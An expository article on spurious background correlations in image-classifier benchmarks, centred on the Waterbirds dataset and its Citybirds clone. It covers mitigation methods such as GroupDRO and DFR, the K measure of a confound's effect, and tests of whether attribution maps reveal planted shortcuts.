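# Benchmark clones with swapped backgrounds as controlled tests of robustness methods

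## Background shortcuts and the Waterbirds benchmark

An image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, can learn to recognise an object partly by its usual background. If someone pastes a cut-out gull onto a picture of the ocean, a classifier trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds will very likely output "waterbird". If they paste the same cut-out onto a picture of a bamboo forest, the classifier may wrongly output "landbird". This happens because most waterbirds in the training pictures had water behind them, and nothing in ordinary training favours the bird over the water as a clue.

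Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this, and they compare them on benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a fixed test set and an agreed score. A benchmark clone is a full copy of such a dataset that changes the misleading background and keeps the rest of the design the same. It works as a control because a method that reduces reliance on backgrounds should do about as well on the copy as on the original. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) introduced the main example, Citybirds, a copy of the Waterbirds benchmark with urban and rural scenes.

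Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), trained an ordinary network on images of birds against water and land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it was right 73.8% of the time. When they replaced every background with plain grey, the same network classified at least 93.7% of each bird type correctly. It had therefore learned what the birds look like, but the backgrounds were interfering with its predictions. They also found that the network's score for a composite picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In a made-up example, if a gull adds 2 points towards "waterbird" and the bamboo forest behind it subtracts 3, the total favours "landbird". An ocean background would instead add to the gull's "waterbird" score.

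### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as a link between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on that link. Work on benchmarks often calls the feature itself a confound or a spurious attribute, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In causal statistics, "confounder" has the narrower meaning of a common cause of two variables. Whether a feature counts as a confound depends on the task. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the confound.

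A group is the set of images that share one label and one value of the confound. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The confound matches the label in the majority groups, such as waterbirds on water, but not in the minority groups.

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function ℓ gives each training image a number that is large when the model's output is badly wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average of those numbers small:

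(1/n) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and n the number of training images. Every image has equal weight, so a group with few images has little effect on the average.

A high overall score can therefore hide a failure. If 950 of 1,000 test pictures have a background that matches the bird, a classifier that uses only the background gets 95% right overall and 0% on the mismatched pictures. A better classifier, right on 941 of the matching pictures and 30 of the 50 mismatched ones, scores 97.1% overall but still gets 40% of the mismatched pictures wrong. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, exposes these failures because it is 0% for the first classifier and at most 60% for the second.

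Real results look much like the second case. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network with ERM on Waterbirds, which they had built for the study. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The same network classified the training images perfectly in all four groups, so the problem could not be seen from its training accuracy. It had fitted the few exceptions without learning anything from them that carried over to new birds.

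### How Waterbirds is built

Sagawa and colleagues began with the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), a set of bird photographs labelled with each bird's species and the pixels it occupies. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. Then they cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a large dataset of scenes. Water scenes came from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and land scenes came from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest". In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

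The 4,795 training images fall into four very unequal groups:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four group sizes but assign them so that waterbirds on water are the largest group. The arrangement shown here follows from the 95% rule and Sagawa and colleagues' count of 56 waterbirds on land.

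Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in Waterbirds by more than three to one, so a waterbird on land has both an unusual background and the less common label. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, therefore lists Waterbirds as having uneven backgrounds and uneven classes as well as a spurious correlation. This means some of a method's gain on Waterbirds could come from handling class imbalance better, which has little to do with backgrounds.

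Unlike the training set, the test set and the validation set that researchers use for tuning place half the birds of each type on water and half on land. With the training proportions, the rare groups would have held too few images for a reliable estimate. This balancing can make average accuracies misleading to compare across papers. Sagawa and colleagues convert their average back to the training proportions, which gives ERM 97.3%, while Yang and colleagues average over the balanced test images and report 84.1%. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the validation set because they controlled which backgrounds the birds were pasted onto, and they warn that tuning on skewed data would be harder and noisier.

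### Five mitigation methods

A mitigation method is a training or correction procedure for reducing a model's reliance on a confound. Five are relevant to the experiments on clones.

Reweighting still uses ERM but multiplies each image's loss by a weight inversely proportional to its group's size. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, and all four groups have the same total weight.

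Resampling achieves the same balance by drawing images from the small groups more often, so that a typical batch holds equal shares of all four groups. The expected objective is the same as under reweighting, but the two methods can produce quite different scores.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is Sagawa and colleagues' own method, and it replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

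max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summing over the n_g images in group g

GroupDRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high, so the weights change during training, whereas reweighting fixes them in advance. However, a large network can drive the loss on every training image to nearly zero, which leaves no worst group to improve. GroupDRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds with standard settings and 84.6% with a much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stops the network from fitting every training image.

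*Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) introduces LISA, which trains on blends of two images. Some blends combine images with the same label but different backgrounds, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land. Others combine images with different labels but the same kind of background, and blend the labels in the same proportion as the images. In both cases, the background no longer reliably predicts the label. LISA did better than blending random pairs or blending only within a group, which suggests that its gains come from how it chooses pairs.

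Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), follows from their grey-background result. If an ERM-trained network already represents the bird well but weights the background too heavily, the whole network doesn't need retraining. DFR freezes every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into a decision, and refits that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This amounts to logistic regression and takes little computation.

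All five methods, as just described, need group labels, which record the background of each image as well as the bird. Reweighting, resampling, GroupDRO and LISA need them for the whole training set, while DFR needs them only for the small set on which it refits the last layer. In Waterbirds the labels required no extra work, since the people who pasted the birds knew which scene they had used. Elsewhere they can be expensive, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice*. Their alternative trains one ordinary model, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the training images the first got wrong, using those images as a stand-in for the minority groups. They still use group labels on a small validation set to choose the settings.

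Without group labels, reweighting and resampling can still balance landbirds against waterbirds, but this doesn't remove the link between bird and background. LISA can no longer use groups to choose which pairs of images to blend. In Yang and colleagues' results without group labels, its scores are identical to those for blending random pairs.

### Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree

A method that does well on Waterbirds may do badly on another benchmark. Bell and colleagues compared benchmarks using scores that Yang and colleagues had published, and found that Waterbirds conflicted most clearly with NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 kinds of object, animal and plant in six contexts (autumn, dim light, grass, outdoors, rock and water). DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++, and across all the methods the two sets of scores were negatively correlated. The scores had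 a standard deviation of about 6 points on both benchmarks, so neither had become too easy to separate the methods.

The table gives Yang and colleagues' worst-group accuracies, in per cent, for ERM and the five methods, with and without group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, with labels | Waterbirds, without | NICO++, with labels | NICO++, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 69.1 | 37.6 | 35.0 |
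| Reweighting | 86.9 | 71.9 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
| Resampling | 77.7 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| GroupDRO | 78.6 | 73.1 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 77.5 | 42.7 | 30.0 |
| DFR | 91.0 | 89.0 | 23.7 | 38.0 |

With labels, DFR scores 22 points above ERM on Waterbirds but 14 below it on NICO++. Without labels, it scores highest of all the methods on both datasets. A likely explanation for the loss on NICO++, though nobody in this exchange tested it, is that refitting the last layer with strict balance across groups works poorly with hundreds of groups. NICO++ has up to 360 pairings of object and context, with about 25 validation images for each. DFR's average accuracy was also lower there, at 75.6% against 84.5% for ERM. This looks like a worse classifier overall, and is weak evidence that DFR relied more on context.

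There are other reasons not to rely on the exact ranks. On NICO++ the worst-group score is the lowest of several hundred accuracies, most of them based on about 50 test images, so one image can shift a group's accuracy by two points. For the columns with labels, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, which shows the best a method could do and raises every method's score. Tuning also matters a good deal. GroupDRO's 78.6% is far below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues got for it on the same dataset after searching over the parameter penalty, a setting missing from the search ranges that Yang and colleagues list. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves and chose settings on validation data, LISA came first on Waterbirds with 87.0%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to images the model already classifies well, came first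 on NICO++.

The negative correlation across the full set of methods is harder to attribute to one method performing unusually badly. It is still hard to interpret, because NICO++ differs from Waterbirds in almost every way. It has 60 classes rather than two, uses ordinary photographs rather than cut-outs, and includes some pairings of object and context that never occur in training. Yang and colleagues do not class it as a spurious-correlation dataset, and it scores low on K, Bell and colleagues' measure of how much a confound adds to a task's difficulty.

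A method that does well on Waterbirds and fails on NICO++ may have learned to ignore backgrounds but failed for another reason, such as the number of classes. Or it may suit the specifics of Waterbirds, such as its 56 waterbirds on land and its four kinds of scenery. The two datasets differ in too many ways for a comparison to distinguish these explanations. A dataset with the same kinds of bird, the same group sizes and the same 95% rule, but different backgrounds, would at least show whether the method's success depended on the original scenes.

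## Building Citybirds: what is swapped and what is kept

Citybirds is a dataset of this kind, made by Bell and colleagues with the scripts Sagawa and colleagues wrote for Waterbirds. They changed only the background pictures. The urban scenes come from the "street" and "downtown" categories of Places365, a version of the Places collection, and the rural scenes from "farm" and "field/cultivated". Each of the four groups in Citybirds has as many images as the corresponding group in Waterbirds. The task is still to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the misleading clue is now whether the background is urban or rural.

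### From bird photograph to composite

The script first labels each of CUB's 200 species as a waterbird or a landbird based on its name. It then keeps CUB's official test set and sets aside a random 20% of the official training photographs for validation. This gives 4,795 images for training, 1,199 for validation and 5,794 for testing.

Next, the script chooses a type of background for each bird and picks a scene of that type. The choice follows the 95% rule in training and an even split in validation and testing, so the Waterbirds test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each type of background (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024, *ExMap*).

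To cut out the bird, the script needs a mask, an image marking which pixels belong to the bird. CUB comes with these masks. For a dataset without them, someone has to make them, although a few hundred may be enough. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses background swaps for training, without relying on CUB's masks. An annotator spent a little over four hours marking 287 Waterbirds images patch by patch, and the researchers trained a detector on these to separate bird from background in the rest.

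The last step is the paste. If f is the original bird photograph, b the new scene at the same size and m the mask, the finished image x is

x = m·f + (1 − m)·b

Each pixel comes from the bird photograph where the mask value m is 1 and from the scene where m is 0. Some masks have values in between along the bird's outline, so a pixel with m = 0.5 is an equal blend of the two images. The mask lines up with the original photograph, so the bird keeps its position, size and pose.

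### Which terms the clone changes

The script's random choices also fit into a formula. Let y be the label and a the type of background. The type depends only on the label, and the scene depends only on the type, so the probability of a particular combination is

P(y) · P(f, m | y) · P(a | y) · P(b | a)

Citybirds changes only the scenes that can stand for each type of background, replacing forests and lakes with farms and streets. It keeps the proportions of waterbirds and landbirds, the proportions of background types, and the bird photographs and masks that appear under each label. The strength of the confound also stays the same, with 95% of birds in the training set and 50% in the test set shown on their usual type of background.

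*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same breakdown, but varies P(a | y) and holds the other factors fixed. It calls a predictor risk-invariant if its expected loss stays the same however P(a | y) changes. A classifier that ignores the type of background has this property. Citybirds keeps the strength of the confound the same and changes the scenery, and researchers train each method afresh on the new pictures. A good score is therefore evidence about a training method rather than about one trained classifier.

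### Are the individual birds matched?

Bell and colleagues matched the number of images in each group, but each bird may not have the same role in Citybirds as in Waterbirds. CUB fixes the test set, so every run of the scripts uses the same 5,794 test birds, each in its original position. But the scripts choose at random which training photographs become validation images, which birds get the unusual background and which scene each bird gets. Sagawa and colleagues warn that running their script again will not recreate Waterbirds exactly, because the random seeds differ.

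Two datasets can have the same number of images in every group and still place the same bird on different types of background. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes a re-creation of Waterbirds that may differ slightly from the original for this reason, although it lists the same four training group sizes.

This matters most for the rare groups. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and a different 56 might be easier or harder to learn from. The draw also affects the test score. Putting a different half of the 1,284 test waterbirds on the unusual background would typically shift an accuracy near 87% by about one point. A difference of a point or two between Waterbirds and Citybirds may therefore not be caused by the change of scenery. Anyone building a new clone can avoid this problem by keeping each bird's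 original split and background type and replacing only the scenes.

### Other changes to the same recipe

Changing other parts of the recipe gives different tests. Bell and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with a weaker or stronger confound by changing one setting in the script. They made others with a plain grey background, or with random coloured noise over the background or the bird. Even heavy noise leaves the bird's outline visible. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) introduces Waterbirds-2S, which adds a semi-transparent watermark as a second confound. In training, the watermark matches the label in 90% of images, and the background matches it in 95%. One version of Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds, gives each breed a dominant background in training and reassigns the backgrounds at test time.

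| What happens to the confound | Change to the recipe | Example | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | New scenes stand for each background type | Citybirds | Whether a method's success depends on the original scenes |
| Removed | Every bird gets a blank or plain background | Grey-background Waterbirds | How well a model does with no background to use |
| Randomised | The background type no longer depends on the label | The balanced Waterbirds test set | How well a model does when the background carries no information |
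| Reversed | The usual pairings change between training and test | Spawrious | What happens when the background points to the wrong label |
| Varied in strength | The share of matching backgrounds moves away from 95% | Bell and colleagues' altered versions of Waterbirds | Whether reliance on the background grows with the correlation |
| Joined by another | A second feature also goes with the label | Waterbirds-2S | Whether reducing reliance on one confound increases reliance on the other |

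Composites make these changes easy because the builder controls every part of the picture. Ordinary photographs offer fewer options. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is hair colour and the confound is gender. Bell and colleagues could vary the strength of that confound only by leaving images out, which also changes the set of faces.

Removing the background complicates the test because a bird on a blank field is unlike anything in the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues remove the backgrounds from the test images only, so their models first meet blank surroundings in the test. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, blanked out the backgrounds of CUB photographs to study three ways of correcting a model that answers questions about images. The question was whether a bird was a land or a water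 species. Blanking raised accuracy from 85.2% to 87.8% with one method and from 83.8% to 92.4% with another, which suggests that the backgrounds had been misleading the model. With the third method, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.0%. That method started with the smallest gap between average and worst-group accuracy, so the unfamiliar look of the pictures is a likelier cause of the drop than the loss of a useful shortcut. Putting another real scene behind the bird avoids this problem.

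### Clones and paired variants

Citybirds is a full dataset, and researchers train every method on it from the start. A paired variant is an edited copy of a single test image, which they show to a classifier that has already finished training. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses pairs of this kind. For each Waterbirds image, its authors keep the bird's pixels and replace the scene b with a scene b′ of the opposite type:

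x′ = m·f + (1 − m)·b′

The new scene comes from the same split and is chosen independently of the kind of bird. The bird is identical in x and x′, so it cannot explain a difference in the classifier's answers. Both pictures are also composites, so each has a pasted outline. Wang and colleagues use a looser test because they compare different photographs of the same species, in which pose and lighting change along with the scene.

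Researchers can use pairs to test whether a particular classifier uses the background, and for which birds. Testing whether the method that produced the classifier would also work on a dataset with other scenes requires new training on a clone, which takes much more computation. For each method, Bell and colleagues tried 16 random settings and then trained the best one with three random seeds, so comparing 22 methods on a single clone takes around 400 training runs.

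Citybirds keeps the confound as strong as it was in Waterbirds. Swapping every background for the opposite type would change the agreement between bird and background in the training set from 95% to 5%, but the balanced test set would stay balanced.

### What Citybirds inherits

A clone keeps everything its builders did not set out to change. Citybirds has the same shortage of waterbirds as Waterbirds, so a method that works mainly by balancing the two labels can improve results on both datasets. Citybirds also uses the same masks. If a mask is slightly too large, it includes a rim of the original photograph, so a gull placed in a street scene may still have a thin line of sea around it.

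The starting model is also shared. Bell and colleagues begin every image experiment with a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This favours methods that rely on what the network already represents. Alavi's experiments give an idea of how much pretraining can matter. On Waterbirds-2S, with a pretrained network, retraining only the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. In a second experiment, where a network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial confounds, last-layer retraining reached 19.0%, against 71.3% for full retraining.

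The two experiments differ in more than the starting model, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that model. Even so, a method like DFR could do well on both Waterbirds and Citybirds and still fail where no suitable pretrained network exists.

### Landbirds with waterbird labels

Waterbirds also contains a labelling error. The script labels a species as a waterbird if its name contains any of 17 strings, such as "albatross" or "grebe". One of these strings is "tern", which also appears in "Western" and "Eastern". As a result, the script labels the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood-Pewee and the Eastern Towhee as waterbirds, although all three are land species.

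The error has spread to other work. Wang and colleagues label the habitat of every CUB species, and they mark the same three as water species but correctly mark the Green-tailed Towhee as a land species. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) follows Sagawa and colleagues' grouping and uses 36 seabird species. Only 33 CUB species belong under the seabird names, and the other three are the landbirds.

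Citybirds almost certainly has the same labeling error. Bell and colleagues report changing only the backgrounds, and the script assigns the labels before it chooses any background. The group sizes also match those of Waterbirds, which they would not if the three species had been corrected, because the correction would move about 70 training images from the waterbirds to the landbirds.

The three species make up roughly 7% of the waterbird images, so a classifier that correctly treated all of them as landbirds could score at most about 93% on the waterbird groups. A network can exceed this by learning to label these species as waterbirds, since the training labels contain the same mistake. The error matters more in the smallest training group, the 56 waterbirds on land. Three or four of these are probably landbirds on an ordinary land background, and reweighting greatly increases their influence.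 Comparing Waterbirds with Citybirds will not reveal these problems, because both datasets contain the mistake.

### Telling streets from farms

Background labels can also be unreliable. A photograph in a lake category might show mostly wooded shore, and one in a forest category might include a stream. Leaving such scenes out of a clone would make the two background types easier to distinguish but reduce variety. With few scenes left, a network might learn to recognise individual pictures instead of the general difference between water and land.

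Ambiguous scenes weaken a confound without changing its nominal strength. Suppose one scene in ten looks like the other type. A background that is labelled as matching the bird 95% of the time then appears to match it only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time. Ambiguous scenes also distort the scores, because a waterbird in front of a forest pond counts as a waterbird on land, but a classifier that relies on water will still get it right.

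Citybirds may have more or less of this ambiguity than Waterbirds. Town and country could be easy to tell apart because streets and city centres contain cars and tall buildings, which a network trained on ImageNet can already detect. But farms have buildings too, and a street lined with trees can look rural. Overall colour, which often differs between open ocean and forest, may also be less useful for separating streets from fields.

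Bell and colleagues expect the effect of a confound to depend on how easily a model can learn it, how often it occurs with the label, and how hard the intended task is. Citybirds holds constant how often the confound occurs with the label, but not how easily a model can learn it. It may also change the difficulty of the task slightly, since a brown bird that blends into a forest could stand out against a street. Photographs of seabirds usually show water, so the pretrained network may already associate the two before it sees any Waterbirds images. It is less likely to associate seabirds with streets or farms.

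One direct check would be to train a simple classifier on the scenes alone, without birds, and compare its accuracy on water versus land with its accuracy on urban versus rural. Bell and colleagues ran a related check on another dataset they built, of animals and plants photographed in Asia and Europe. A simple classifier using features from a pretrained network could distinguish animals from plants but did no better than chance at identifying the region.

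## Measuring how much a confound matters, and checking the measure

Bell and colleagues needed a measure of the confound's whole effect to compare how much the scenes in Citybirds and Waterbirds interfere with recognising birds. A classifier trained on scenes alone would show only how easily a network can tell a street from a farm.

The usual measure of a confound's strength is mutual information, which expresses how much one variable helps to predict another. For the label Y and the type of background A, it is

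I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a)) ]

The sum runs over the groups, and P(y, a) is the share of images with label y and background a. The result is zero when background and label are independent. Yang and colleagues rescale it to 2I(Y; A) / (H(Y) + H(A)), where the entropy H measures how evenly a variable's values are spread. The rescaled value is 1 when background and label always go together. It is 0.67 for the group sizes of the Waterbirds training set.

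This calculation uses only a table of counts, not the images. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the original background labels, the result would still be 0.67, even though a network could no longer use the background to predict the type of bird. The result would also be 0.67 if the noise covered the birds instead, even though a network would then have little besides the background to learn from.

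Theoretical work treats the frequency of a confound and its ease of learning as separate quantities. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a network learns the confound faster than the intended feature early in training:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here α is the share of training images in which the confound agrees with the label, and βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the confound and of the intended feature. With α at 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the model favors the background over the bird if the background is more than about 1.1 times as strong. Replacing the background with noise leaves α unchanged but reduces βˢ to nearly zero. The condition shows why counts are not enough, but nobody can determine the two strengths from a dataset, and the paper leaves them as unknowns. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*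 (2025) likewise uses separate quantities for the strength of the correlation and the simplicity of the spurious feature.

### K compares two trained networks

Bell and colleagues get around this by training networks and measuring the damage. They train one network with ERM and a second, otherwise identical, with reweighting. They then take the test images of the worst group, X, with their correct labels, Y, and compute

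K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted model) / P(Y | X, ERM model) ]

Suppose the reweighted model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gives it 0.3. The ratio is 2.67, and its natural logarithm is about 0.98. If both models gave the correct label the same probability, K would be zero.

The formula contains no average over images. Read literally, it uses the probability of getting every label in the group right at once, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per image. Each waterbird group in the Waterbirds test set has 642 images, and if all of them resembled the example, K would be about 630. Bell and colleagues report 1.32 for Waterbirds, so their values must be averages. The most natural version is

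K = (1/n) Σ [ log p_RW(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log p_ERM(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where n is the number of images in the group. This is the ERM model's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted model's, or 1.20 − 0.22 in the example. On this reading, a K of 1.32 means that the reweighted model typically gives the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM model does.

Two datasets can therefore have the same accuracies but different values of K if the ERM model is more confident in its mistakes on one of them. If the ERM model gives a correct label a probability of 0.001 and the reweighted model gives it 0.8, that image adds almost seven times as much to the sum as the one in the example, although accuracy counts one mistake in each case.

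Bell and colleagues call K a Bayes factor. Statisticians normally use that term for a ratio of probabilities averaged over all the parameter settings each model allows. K uses one trained network of each kind, so it is closer to an ordinary likelihood ratio on test data.

### Edits that should move K in a known direction

Nobody knows the true value of K for Waterbirds, so Bell and colleagues could not check their estimate against it. Instead, they edited datasets in ways that should raise or lower K and checked whether the estimate changed as expected.

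| Change | Expected effect on K | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confound agrees with the label more often (Waterbirds and CelebA) | Rises | Rose |
| More noise over the backgrounds | Falls | Fell |
| Plain grey background | Falls | Fell, to about the same level as with full noise |
| More noise over backgrounds that are unrelated to the label | Does not fall | Did not fall |
| More noise over the birds | Rises | Rose |
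| A share of the background labels flipped at random | Detects the confound less well | Detected it less well |

The grey background guards against a flaw in the noise test. A large network can memorise each image's own noise pattern, so the noisy background might still affect training. Flat grey has no pattern to memorise, and the two edits led to equivalent results.

Adding noise over the birds is the most informative edit because it changes neither the backgrounds nor the counts. K still rose, so it responds to the difficulty of the intended task as well as to the confound. Bell and colleagues wanted K to do this, but it means that a high K alone does not show that the background is unusually strong.

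If 10% of the background labels in the Waterbirds training set are flipped, K understates the confound. The group labelled "waterbirds on land" grows from 56 images to about 156, but only about 50 of those show a bird on land. The rest come from the far larger group of waterbirds on water. Reweighting then puts most of its extra weight on the mislabelled images, which makes the two networks more alike.

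### Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants

Bell and colleagues also computed K for two datasets of their own. One of them, Citybirds, has new scenery but the same birds and group sizes as Waterbirds, so its K should be similar. K was 1.32 for both Citybirds and Waterbirds.

In the other dataset, Animals vs. Plants, the confound is whether a photograph was taken in Asia or Europe. A simple classifier could not tell photographs from the two regions apart, so the confound should do little harm. The dataset therefore serves as a negative control, a case in which the effect under study should be absent or small. Its photographs come from GeoYFCC, a collection with location data, and none shows people. Its group sizes match those of Waterbirds exactly, so mutual information is 0.67 for all three datasets. K, however, was 0.22, so the reweighted model gave the correct label only about 1.25 times as much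 probability as the ERM model.

Reweighting corrects the shortage of waterbirds as well as the link between bird and background, so some of the 1.32 could come from balancing the labels. The control, Animals vs. Plants, has the same shortage of one label, but reweighting brought little benefit there. This suggests that class imbalance explains only a small part of the value for Waterbirds.

The comparison is loose, though, because a network pretrained on ImageNet can probably separate animals from plants much more easily than waterbirds from landbirds, and an easy task lowers K regardless of the confound. The low value could reflect the easy task, the hidden region or both. The grey-background version of Waterbirds is a closer control because it keeps the birds.

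### How stable K is

K depends on using reweighting as the method that resists the confound, so Bell and colleagues recomputed it with GroupDRO instead. Across all their benchmarks and edited datasets, the two versions correlated at r = 0.97. They also changed the learning rate and the batch size, making the same changes for both networks, and each new set of K values correlated with the original at above 0.9. They left NICO++ and Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from many countries, out of the batch-size runs because training on them became unstable.

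These results support using K to order datasets from weak to strong confounds, but they are weaker evidence for particular values of K. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be perfect even if every K were half as large. It can also stay above 0.9 when single values shift noticeably, if the datasets' K values are spread widely enough. The exact match between Waterbirds and Citybirds might therefore not hold at a different learning rate. Reweighting and GroupDRO also use the same group labels, so swapping one for the other does not test how much K depends on those labels.

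### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues use K to help assess whether a benchmark can measure robustness to confounds. They set three requirements.

ERM failure means that ordinary training (ERM) should do badly on the groups where the confound is misleading. If ERM already does well on those groups, a mitigation method has nothing to fix. This problem occurs elsewhere in robustness research. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* points out that ERM often gets the highest accuracy on popular tests with shifted data, and attributes this to test sets in which the spurious correlation doesn't change in a harmful way.

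A benchmark should have discriminative power, meaning that it separates the methods. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies. They acknowledge that one outlying method can inflate this figure.

Convergent validity is the property that tests of the same thing give similar results. Here, K defines which benchmarks count as testing the same thing. For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues compare the difference in K with the agreement between the methods' scores, which should fall as the difference grows. Suppose three benchmarks differ in K from a fourth by 0, 0.4 and 1.1. If their scores correlate with the fourth's at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, a line through those points has a slope of about −0.7, and the fourth benchmark has good convergent validity. A flat line would mean that similarity in K does not predict whether the methods will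 perform similarly.

Animals vs. Plants met the requirements for ERM failure and discriminative power but had low convergent validity. MultiNLI, a text benchmark built for another purpose, had the same pattern, and a benchmark based on ImageNet-9 met none of the three requirements. The result for Animals vs. Plants is useful because its confound hardly matters, yet a researcher who checked only the first two requirements would have accepted it as a test of robustness to confounds. ERM can do badly on a small group for other reasons, such as a shortage of one label, and methods can differ in how they handle that shortage.

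The slope is fragile because it is computed from about ten points at most. Citybirds and Waterbirds also affect each other's results. Each gives the other a point where the difference in K is zero, and because they share the same birds, they are likely to agree for reasons that have little to do with K. Including a clone can therefore make its original look more valid. Computing the original's slope without the clone would show how much this matters.

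### What makes a background easy to use

K combines how common a confound is, how easy it is to learn and how hard the main task is into one number. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) try to separate these factors by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label in training) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

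They began with artificial data for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. One feature predicted the right label 90% of the time and another 85% of the time. When they made the less reliable feature 64 times larger in the input, deep networks relied on it more than the best classifier would. They also proved that a simplified two-layer network with a standard nonlinearity favours the more available of two equally predictive features, while a purely linear one has no such preference.

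Hermann and colleagues then built training sets from Waterbirds, each with 800 to 1,200 images and equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which removes the class imbalance of the original. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. They also edited the scenes by enlarging the bird, deleting up to eight of the nine squares in a grid, turning the scene grey-scale, filtering out fine detail, or adding one of two kinds of noise. For each type of edit they trained at least 500 networks and tested them on birds with the opposite type of background.

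Accuracy on these birds rose as the background became smaller, noisier, blurrier or less colourful, even when the background predicted the label just as well. The result held for a small network trained from scratch and for a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50 with a new last layer, though pretraining reduced the problem. Enlarging the bird is the hardest of these edits to interpret because, unlike deleting squares, it makes the bird easier to see as well as hiding the scene.

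These experiments support Bell and colleagues' noise test without using a reweighted network or K. They also suggest caution about Citybirds, because colour evidently helps make the original backgrounds easy to use. If colour is less useful in Citybirds but K is the same, something else in the urban and rural scenes may be making up for it. Applying the same edits to Citybirds would show whether networks use its backgrounds in the same way.

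### Planting a confound to test explanations

Other researchers plant a confound to create a network that is certain to rely on it, then test whether explanation methods reveal that reliance. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown skies and bamboo forests with no animal in them, the trained network gave 97% of them the label of the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

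They then applied 15 attribution methods, which produce a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map covering only the background, and two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a more lenient target, which accounts for how each method responds to the background alone. Most of the maps pointed to the planted confound, but this did not reliably help people reject the faulty model. A study with 54 participants tested three of the methods. With two of them, the median willingness to recommend the model was 2 out of 5 for the faulty model and 4 for a sound one. With the third, it was 3 for both.

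A follow-up study dealt with people who don't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They confirmed each network's reliance on the planted signal with a "spurious score". This is the share of images, among those the network does not assign to the target class, that switch to that class when the signal is added. A network that scores above 0.85 counts as relying on the signal, and one that scores below 0.1 for every signal counts as normal.

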